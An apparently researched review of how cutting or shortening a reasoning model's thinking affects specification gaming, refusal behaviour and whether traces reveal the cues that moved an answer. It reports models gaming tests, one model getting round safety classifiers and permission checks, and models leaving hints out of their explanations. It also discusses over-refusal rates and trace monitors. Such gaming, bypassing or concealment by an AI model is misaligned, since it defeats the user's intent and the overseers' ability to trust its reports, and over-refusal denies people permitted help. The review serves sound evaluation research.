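ICBench's grading file gives the model no real opportunity to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tests that do. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something the developers or users did not intend. In one test, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong option will earn the most points. In another, it writes a program to pass a set of tests, one of which expects an incorrect result. In a third, it can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

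In a comparison of six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all six gamed their tests more often at high reasoning effort than at low. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, so the effect is uncertain for each of those three. But if effort made no difference, all six would move in this direction only about once in 64 times.

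Despite the overall increase, results differed widely between tasks. For every model, more effort reduced gaming in at least one test. In the sales test, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales at higher effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more reasoning effort could plausibly make a model either less or more likely to game a test. Thinking gives a model that games tests by habit a chance to reconsider, but it also helps the model find a plan when gaming requires one. More thinking also makes a model better at difficult tasks, and some of these shortcuts take skill to carry out.

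The two Claude models gamed the tests least often at low effort. With no reasoning, they did so at least as often as at high effort. This fits ICBench's finding that removing the thinking stage makes models more responsive to cues, and it suggests that reducing thinking and removing it can have opposite effects. An operator who tested only high effort and no reasoning might see little difference and miss the improvement at low effort.

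Shortening a model's reasoning without retraining leaves the effects of earlier training in place. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions trained to reason through reinforcement learning, including QwQ-32B. In every pair, the trained version gamed the tests more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A tendency learned in training is stored in the weights, so it could still affect the answer when the thinking stage is short or empty.

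Newer models have since replaced the ones in these effort comparisons. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to make claims that contradicted its own knowledge when it rated the harm as low. These results compare different models rather than different effort levels, so they don't show whether lowering the effort would help.

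### Which cues reasoning can help against

Reasoning probably helps most when it gives the model an answer that does not depend on the cue. For example, the model can calculate that four packs at £2 each cost £8, whichever option the top student chose. Feng and colleagues found that when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the text usually did not argue against the hint or even examine the hinted option more closely. The model seems to have worked through the question as usual and reached its own answer.

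This should work against a user's guess, a majority opinion or a run of earlier answers that are all A, if the model can solve the problem in the space it has. It should work less well on matters of opinion, which calculation can't settle, and Feng and colleagues did find more sycophancy there. When a source is flawed, the model needs to make a particular check, and a longer trace doesn't help if that check never affects the conclusion. Reasoning could backfire when the cue reveals that the grader can be exploited, since the model may use the extra thinking to work out how to exploit it.

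When a model can solve a problem, the risk from shortening its reasoning depends on whether the cut comes before or after it has worked out its own answer. In the pens example, a model stopped after "Packs of three" has no better evidence than the student's choice, but by "So £8" it has its own answer to compare with that choice.

With early exit, which ICBench did not test, a hint could influence when the model stops reasoning as well as what it answers. If the hint makes the model lean towards A from the start, its early trial answers could be confident enough for DEER, or unanimous enough for DynaSor, to stop the model before it has done any arithmetic. An experimenter could check this by running both methods with and without hints and comparing how early they stop.

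## Does cutting the thinking change what a model refuses?

For most requests, cutting the thinking does not change whether a model refuses. In tests of four open models, between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome with thinking on and off. Without thinking, three of the models tended to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while the fourth refused fewer. There is much less evidence on whether cutting the thinking affects how consistently a model refuses the same request when it is framed differently.

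### Why thinking might help

Developers train models to refuse requests that could cause serious harm and to answer those that only sound dangerous. Asking how to "kill" a frozen computer program is harmless despite the violent word, and a harmful request may be disguised as fiction or professional research. A model can therefore fail by helping with a harmful request, called harmful compliance, or by refusing a harmless one, called over-refusal.

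Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that recent work did not support the expectation that a thinking stage reduces both, though they call it intuitive. The reduction seems likely because thinking gives the model room to compare a request with its principles before it answers. Cutting the thinking should then increase both.

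Some evidence suggests that cutting the thinking can change what a model refuses. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted segments of thinking traces by their role. Questions about whether a request breaks safety rules were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. They were also the type of segment most likely to be followed immediately by a refusal. When Kim and colleagues inserted such questions into the traces of a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, its share of safe responses on one set of harmful requests rose from 53% to 90%.

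A hard budget or an early exit could end a trace before the model generates this question. But a model that is already likely to refuse may simply be more likely to generate the question, in which case cutting it would have little effect on whether the model refuses.

### ICBench's refusal scores

ICBench tests refusals with AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, using its environment and customer framings. These are Yang and colleagues' normalized inconsistency scores with full thinking:

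| Distilled DeepSeek model | Score | Qwen3 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.196 | 0.6B | 0.205 |
| 7B | 0.176 | 1.7B | 0.109 |
| 14B | 0.145 | 4B | 0.019 |
| | | 8B | 0.015 |
| | | 14B | 0.017 |

Refusals hardly changed in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. Size can't be the only reason, since the DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored more than eight times as high as the Qwen3 model of the same size.

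Switching between development and deployment changed more refusals than switching between free and paid users, as the prompts' wording would suggest. The development prompt says that moderation constraints do not apply and that the model may bypass standard filters, while the deployment prompt forbids harmful content. This makes the development prompt closer to a mild jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) than to a neutral change of setting.

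Yang and colleagues give no separate refusal scores for shortened reasoning, but they give an example. Under NoThinking, DeepSeek-R1-14B refused a request about teaching children to use firearms in the deployment framing, but in the development framing it offered general advice that stressed adult supervision, safe handling and the law.

The outcome changed, but many people would prefer the second reply to the refusal. Yang and colleagues also don't show how the model handled the same request with full thinking, so we can't tell from this example whether skipping the thinking caused the difference.

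Thinking could even give a framing more influence. When DeepSeek-R1-14B refused to write a hacking script, it gave the deployment rules as a reason in its traces, both with full thinking and with a prompted budget. With NoThinking, it refused in 30 tokens without mentioning the rules. A model that reasons from the rules in its prompt may reach a different conclusion when the prompt removes them.

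### The Princeton study

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how often models refused 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts are worded to hide their purpose, and the harmless ones come from benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Four classifier models labelled each final answer, ignoring the thinking trace.

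The first two columns of figures below are for full thinking. The last column shows the general direction of change when thinking is off.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Refuses more of both kinds |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Refuses more of both kinds |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Refuses more of both kinds |
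| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | Refuses fewer of both kinds |

Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals. The majority outcome was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. No model showed both less harmful compliance and less over-refusal with thinking on. Thinking mostly made a model either more willing or less willing to help in general.

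Comparing only majority outcomes can miss smaller changes. If a model refuses a prompt in 15 of 32 responses with thinking and in none without it, the majority outcome is the same. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting any shift in the refusal rate, and reached largely the same conclusion, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

They also cut traces at fixed fractions of their length and forced an answer, much as a hard budget does. Most of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request as more of the trace remained, so an operator who stops these models early should expect them to refuse more of both. The trend was reversed for gpt-oss-20b, so the same cut would make it more helpful and less safe. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little difference.

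### How early the outcome is settled

Thinking may have little effect on refusals because the outcome is largely set before thinking starts. Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking whether it would eventually refuse. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant response. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A similar probe given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing. The internal state became a strong predictor of refusal as the model finished processing the prompt.

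Pooling harmful and harmless prompts gave even higher values, from 0.90 to 0.97, probably because a probe can do fairly well on this mixture just by detecting harmful requests.

An outcome can be predictable and still depend on the thinking. A teacher may be sure that a good pupil will solve the pens problem, but the pupil may still need to write out the working. The probe was also far from perfect, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) between 76% and 88%.

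Ri and colleagues therefore checked how settled the outcome was at different points in a trace. They generated eight answers from each cut and calculated

variance = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The result is 1 for an even split, 0.44 if seven of the eight answers agree, and 0 if all do. The average was already below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the trace remained. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome.

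This measure does not fully support that conclusion, because it only compares answers from the same cut. If a trace produced eight compliant answers when cut at 20% of its length and eight refusals when cut at 60%, it would score 0 at both points, even though the thinking in between had reversed the outcome.

Ri and colleagues looked more closely at sentences where a trace swings from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards helping, or the reverse. They generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. Most of them came when at least 95% of answers already agreed.

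The remaining swings did affect the answers, 87% to 98% of them in the direction the text suggested. So a model's reasoning can change whether it refuses, but it seldom does. When it does, cutting the reasoning just before the swing would change the outcome.

### Reminders and the trade-off

If self-questioning leads to better decisions, inserting the questions should reduce harmful compliance without much over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tried Kim and colleagues' method on their four models:

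| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

Every model became safer on harmful requests and less helpful on harmless ones. With the reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning refused a slightly larger share of the harmless prompts (70.4%) than of the harmful ones (66.7%). Ri and colleagues compared nine defences, some of which retrain the model, and found none that improved both safety and helpfulness for any model.

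Improvement on both measures is a strict standard, however. A simple alternative is the gap between the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones:

refusal gap = (100% − harmful compliance) − over-refusal

The reminders widened this gap from 8.2 to 22.6 percentage points for Olmo-3-7B-Think, but for Phi-4-Reasoning it fell from 14.2 to −3.7. Some of Olmo's gain may come just from refusing more often, since a model that refuses very little has little room to show a gap. This does not show that Olmo gained nothing from the reminders. The same caution applies to the comparison of thinking on and off.

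The right balance also depends on what users ask. If one request in 100 is harmful and Olmo's changes apply to every request, the reminders would prevent about 38 harmful responses per 10,000 requests and cause about 2,350 extra mistaken refusals. Real traffic would produce far fewer of these refusals, because the harmless prompts in the study look unusually suspicious.

### Why a safer model can be less consistent

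ICBench and the Princeton study can seem to disagree about whether shortening makes refusals worse because they measure different things. ICBench measures whether the outcome stays the same when the framing changes, while Ri and colleagues measure how often the model refuses. A model can be perfectly consistent by refusing everything or by helping with everything.

Qwen3-8B had the most stable refusals in ICBench, but it complied with harmful requests more often than the other three models in the Princeton study. This held for both the disguised requests and AdvBench, where Qwen3-8B helped with 11.9% of requests and the others each helped with 3% to 4%.

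Such low rates leave little room for inconsistency, just as GPT-5's near-perfect scores on the law school test left little room for changed answers. A low ICBench score on openly harmful requests therefore doesn't show that a model would be equally stable on harder ones. Ri and colleagues excluded AdvBench from their main comparison because models do so well on it that the results show little.

Shortening could also improve one property while harming the other. Consider a model's refusals of 100 harmful requests, with made-up numbers:

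| | Deployment framing | Development framing |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 60 refusals | The same 60 refusals |
| No thinking | 90 refusals | 70 refusals |

Without thinking, the model is safer in both framings but less consistent, since at least 20 outcomes now depend on the framing. An operator who looked only at the consistency score would reject the safer setting. Results from the deployment framing alone don't show that changing the system prompt can undo much of the benefit. Neither measure includes how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

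### Earlier tests on DeepSeek models

Results from early 2025 had already suggested that skipping the thinking could make models safer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested distilled DeepSeek models with a thinking stage that was empty, contained one short remark, or was forced by software to continue. The table shows the share of safe responses to 250 jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Normal thinking | Empty stage | Short remark | Forced longer thinking |
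|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| 7B | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| 14B | 54.8% | 97.6% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| 70B | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

On a second set, of 310 undisguised harmful requests, leaving the thinking stage empty raised the share of safe responses from 19–55% to 95–99.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct that thinking can override.

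Part of the rise may come from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues score the trace and the answer together, so a harmful trace can make a response count as unsafe even if the model then refuses. On the undisguised requests, 22.4% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Emptying the thinking stage removes the unsafe trace, so these responses would count as safe even if their answers stayed the same. But the gains on these requests were 44 to 76 percentage points, so scoring is unlikely to explain all of them.

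This comparison also contains no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the models became better at recognising harm or started to refuse almost anything suspicious. The Princeton results make the second explanation plausible, although Ri and colleagues did not run their on-off comparison on these models.

A model that refuses immediately can also refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tests a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal. Retraining caused this, so NoThinking doesn't necessarily have the same effect. The retrained model would still have scored very well on a test with only harmful prompts, because such a test can't detect over-refusal.

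The short remark was less effective than the empty stage for every model in the table. It includes the words "I can answer it without thinking much", which commit the model to answering, so the text an operator inserts may matter as much as the amount of thinking it replaces. Ri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first few tokens of a response strongly influence refusals in models without a thinking stage, and that changing those tokens can bypass safety training. The dummy sentence in NoThinking also comes at the start of the response, though it doesn't commit the model to answering.

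Training a model to reason can also change what it refuses. Kini, Reddy and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused 82.7% of short, harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the original models (*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, 2026). Turning thinking off may not reverse this change.

### What system cards report

Commercial developers publish refusal rates in the system cards that accompany new models. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of requests that violated Anthropic's policies. It refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and extended thinking raised the rate. Thinking also increased over-refusal in gpt-oss-20b, but not in the other three Princeton models.

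The change is much smaller than the over-refusal rates of 6% to 45% in the Princeton study, but the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. When a model already handles 99.78% of harmful requests safely, there is little room to measure any further benefit from thinking. It would take harder prompts to show whether turning thinking off matters.

Later system cards describe the same trade-off from one model version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. But the trade-off is not inevitable. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

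Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on Claude's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The developer wants the system prompt to affect refusals, but ICBench would count any resulting change as inconsistency. A test of shortened thinking should therefore use the operator's system prompt, because results without one may not hold in deployment.

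## Does a shortened response still show what moved the answer?

A shortened response often shows less of what moved the answer. Small open models more often leave out a hint that influenced their answer when they have to be brief, and when reasoning is stopped early, the trace justifies even a correct answer less well. Neither result means that the models have become less honest. Short traces don't always omit hints, since some models trained to reason briefly still mention most of them.

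### Three ways an explanation can fail

These are shortened versions of the examples that Yang and colleagues give for ICBench's three failures of explanation:

| Failure | Thinking trace | Answering stage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disagreement | Concludes that the answer is 70 | Adds 189 and 385, gets 777 and gives that as the answer |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Finds that its result is not among the options and blames a typo or its own miscalculation | Presents option A as the correct answer, based on the information provided |
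| Withholding | Sets out the steps of a solution | Gives A as the result of the computation and never mentions the prompt's remark that everyone chose A |

Self-disagreement is the easiest to check, since it only requires comparing two answers. Checking for rationalization requires judging whether the explanation matches the route the model took. A response can count as withholding only if neither the trace nor the explanation mentions the cue.

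With full thinking, the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, contradicted their own traces in more than 30% of cases where a cue or framing had changed the answer. Rationalization was widespread in all eight models.

### What happened under a token budget

Yang and colleagues also measured the thinking share, the fraction of a response's tokens that are thinking tokens. Under the prompted budget, it fell from 0.78 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.37 for Qwen3-4B, while withholding rose. They conclude that when a model has to be brief, it cuts the reasoning that users may never see and keeps the details of its final output, which makes it harder to supervise.

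The paper also states that shortening increases inconsistency between reasoning and explanation in general. But withholding is the only one of the three failures it reports for shortened responses, and it shows the increase in charts, without numbers in the text. Under NoThinking, the other two failures can't occur in the usual sense, because the dummy sentence contains no conclusion to contradict and no guess to cover up. They could occur under the prompted budget, where a model might contradict its trace more or less often than it would without the budget.

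The thinking share is also hard to interpret by itself. If Qwen3-8B's answering stage stayed the same length, its thinking stage must have shrunk by 86%. But the share also falls when the answering stage grows, which happens when the model does some of its reasoning there. An average share of 0.33 could come from responses that are each one-third thinking, or from a mixture in which most responses skip the thinking stage.

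Some of the rise in withholding may come from answers that changed by chance. Suppose a cue changes 80 answers and the model mentions it in 60 of them, while another 20 answers change by chance. If the judge is told that the cue caused all 100 changes, as ICBench's judge is, it may find the cue unmentioned in 40% of them. If shortening makes 60 more answers change by chance, that figure rises to 63%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 60 of the 80 answers that the cue changed. The effect would be smaller if the judge sometimes replied that the model didn't use the cue, as ICBench allows.

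### Where models mention a hint

A response without a thinking trace lacks the part where models usually mention hints. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 responses that chose the hinted wrong option. He then searched the trace and the answer separately for words that refer to the hint.

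| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Deleting the traces from these responses would raise the share that never mention the hint from 11.8% to 67.2%, without changing the answers or the text the user reads. We should therefore expect withholding to rise sharply under NoThinking even if the model is no more likely than before to omit the hint from its explanation. The rise could be smaller, since a model with no trace might mention the hint in its explanation instead. Young did not test shortened responses.

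How much a reader loses by seeing only the answer depends on the model and the type of hint. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did. Only 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's responses mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, models mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was improperly obtained information, 62.7% of responses mentioned it only in the trace.

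These figures probably exaggerate the gap between trace and answer. The search counts ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", and a trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident. The figures also include responses in which the model would have picked the same wrong option without the hint.

### Is this scheming?

Yang and colleagues call all three failures "scheming", a word that in AI safety usually describes a model that hides its aims from its overseers. ICBench, however, measures omissions and mismatches in text. Its judge has to decide whether the model "concealed" a cue, but it receives only the cue, the question and the response, none of which establishes a motive.

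Ordinary mistakes explain some of the results better than intentional deception does. In the example of self-disagreement, 189 and 385 add up to 574, so the model's second answer is an arithmetic error. The smallest models also had the highest rates of self-disagreement, which fits incompetence better than a plan. As for withholding, a model that has to use fewer tokens than usual must leave something out, and a remark about other students is an obvious candidate. Young suggests that the gap between traces and answers is a by-product of training, not intentional deception, though he did not test this either.

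To test whether a model omits the cue deliberately, researchers could keep the cue and the response length fixed and change only whether the model expects someone to check its reasoning. If the model left out the cue mainly when it expected a check, concealment would be a reasonable explanation. The motive makes little difference to someone reading a single response, because the cue is missing either way, but it does affect the remedy. Asking the model to list what influenced its answer might fix an omission caused by brevity, but it would be a poor defence against deliberate concealment.

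### Justification after an early exit

In their audit of early exit, Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether the trace left after a stop supports the answer. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the question, reference information, the remaining trace and the final answer, and had it score the justification from 10 to 100. They did this separately for 100 responses with right answers and 100 with wrong answers.

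The table gives the average scores for correct answers, first with full thinking and then with DEER.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2 → 66.3 | 88.4 → 82.8 | 89.4 → 79.1 | 88.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9 → 90.3 | 90.2 → 83.7 | 95.8 → 85.1 | 90.8 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2 → 87.7 | 93.8 → 86.6 | 93.1 → 85.6 | 93.7 → 66.7 |
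| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 → 70.6 | 66.8 → 62.9 | 89.1 → 83.2 | 87.2 → 63.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues made the same comparison for three other methods, and the score was lower than with full thinking in 63 of the 64 cases. The exception was a 2.8-point gain for TERMINATOR, which relies on a trained module. All 48 comparisons for training-free methods showed a loss, averaging about 10 points for DEER, 12 for EntroCut, which tracks the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and 13 for DTSR-1, which checks whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. TERMINATOR also had the largest loss, 73 points for Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA.

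So a shortening method can keep the right answer but cut some of the reasoning that supports it, which an accuracy score won't show. In the pens example, a trace that stops after "Packs of three" may still lead to £8, but a reader can't check that answer from the trace.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the loss. The questions a model answers correctly after an early exit may not be the same ones it answers correctly with full thinking, and little reasoning supports a correct guess. DEER's losses were smallest overall on LiveCodeBench, where guessing a working program is nearly impossible, and largest on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice. Also, the score applies to the remaining trace, so if the model completes its derivation in the answering stage, the user may see a better justification than the score suggests.

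Full traces also have weaknesses. Among full-thinking responses that scored below 50, the judge found that the trace contradicted the final answer in 49.0% and lacked a sufficient derivation in 36.1%. These contradictions resemble ICBench's self-disagreement and occur even without shortening. The shares were similar for DEER, at 54.4% and 38.8%. These percentages describe only the weak responses, so they don't measure how many more weak responses early exit produced. They still support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that a better stopping rule can't repair gaps already present in the full reasoning.

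Wrong answers can also score high. With full thinking, Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers on TruthfulQA averaged 80.5, above the 66.7 average for its correct answers under DEER.

PUMA, the method from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, is designed to avoid stopping in the middle of an argument by waiting for the reasoning to repeat itself. A small trained model flags steps that add nothing new to the one before, and PUMA normally stops only if the trial answers at two flagged steps agree with high confidence. The paper reports 26.2% fewer tokens on average across five models, with no loss of accuracy or of quality in the remaining reasoning.

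Stopping at a repeated step is sensible, since what follows is more likely to be repetition too. However, Nguyen and colleagues left PUMA out of their justification test, and its accuracy held up less well in their experiments. On mathematics and science, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.651 with PUMA and 0.802 with full thinking. Nguyen and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.90, while PUMA's developers used 0.98, so their version may have stopped too readily.

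### Why a weaker justification may not be less faithful

Nguyen and colleagues point out that their scores are based on the visible text and can't show whether that text represents the model's internal computation. A trace can contain a complete argument that had no influence on the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b reach an answer before their reasoning traces reveal it. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: using a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, forcing the model to answer at that point, and asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has reached an answer that its text does not yet reveal.

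This happened mostly on easier questions. Boppana and colleagues compared how much accuracy the classifier gained from further text with how much the model that read only the text gained. For DeepSeek-R1, the two gains differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, but by only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state even on hard questions.

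If a model is already sure of £8 when it starts on the pens problem, a trace that stops after one sentence would get a poor justification score, even though the missing calculation may have played no part in the answer. On a problem that the model must work through, the same cut removes reasoning that the answer depends on. Text that follows an early answer may still matter, since the model may be checking that answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, which suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty.

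The scores also depend on how well a language model can judge reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models assess analyses of possible security flaws in code. Although the jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, it chose the right label for only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Labelling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%. Across three tested models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

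ICBench's judge may well do better, because checking whether a trace mentions a hint is easier than judging security analysis. In a second test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that reading the trace helped.

### Training a model to reason briefly

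The most detailed evidence on shorter reasoning and oversight comes from retrained models. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with three kinds of reinforcement learning. ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a fixed limit during training. L1 puts a target length in the prompt, and the group length penalty (GLP) rewards a correct response for being shorter than others to the same problem. They used three target lengths for L1, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

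They define faithfulness by whether the trace helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Other language models see a question, such as whether a patient has diabetes, along with the tested model's answer. They then predict its answer for a similar patient, once without the trace from the first question and once with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without the trace and a₁ their accuracy with it, then

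faithfulness = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For Qwen3-8B before the extra training, the trace raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 29.8% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but some models kept their faithfulness with much shorter traces.

| Model and method | Change in trace length | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | −42% | 29.8% → 29.6% |
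| Qwen3-8B, GLP | −65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | −29% | 38.4% → 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | −75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with a 1,000-token target | about −70% | 38.4% → 21.3% |

Most of the losses in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers, not from missing information. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good its explanation is. Before the L1 training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for almost nobody else. Afterwards, it also predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all 15 settings,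 the change in faithfulness correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and less with the change in length (0.46).

Monitorability, the second property, is whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell that a cue influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculate it as

monitorability = d × √(n₀ × n₁)

Here d is the monitor's detection rate, n₀ is the share of responses without the cue that it correctly leaves unflagged, and n₁ is the same share for responses where the cue was present but the model chose a different answer. Suppose a cue raises the share of responses that choose the suggested answer from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of the responses that choose it with the cue present are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags 45% of all the responses that choose it with the cue present, d is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. With n₀ at 1 and n₁ at 0.81, the score is 0.75 × 0.9,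 or about 0.68.

When the cue was a user's political leaning or other preference, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

Cues in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues chose a particular option, became harder to detect under the heaviest compression. With L1's 512-token target, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified the trace as ignoring the cue in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument (37% of responses, up from 11%). These changes closely resemble ICBench's withholding and rationalization.

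Lack of room doesn't fully explain the losses. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. How far a trace had shrunk from the model's usual length predicted the loss better than its actual length did. A model needs only one sentence to say that a colleague's opinion decided its answer, but a heavily compressed model may no longer write that sentence.

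### What this means for cuts without training

Lewis-Lim and colleagues show that a much shorter trace can still reveal a cue, so shortening doesn't inevitably cause the increase in withholding that Yang and colleagues found. The two findings may even agree, since the prompted budget in ICBench could have shortened the thinking about as much as the heaviest compression did.

Training can teach a model which sentences to keep, while a hard budget removes whatever comes last. If the model describes the user's views at the start of its trace, the description will probably survive a cut. If it considers a colleague's opinion only at the end, to decide between two options, a cut may remove the mention and perhaps also the opinion's influence on the answer. NoThinking leaves a trace-reading monitor with nothing to read, so the monitor would never flag anything and its monitorability score would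 be zero.

The link between consistency and faithfulness is more likely to carry over to shortened reasoning, because it doesn't depend on why the answers became less consistent. If shortening the reasoning makes a model's answers vary more, its trace becomes a worse guide to what the model will do on a similar question, even if every sentence in the trace is accurate.

Qwen3-8B appears in both ICBench and the study of trained shortening, so a direct comparison is possible. An experimenter could use a prompted or hard budget to make the original model's traces as long as those of the trained versions, then measure faithfulness and monitorability in the same way. If the original model mentioned cues less often at the same length, the difference would be due to how the trace was shortened rather than its length.
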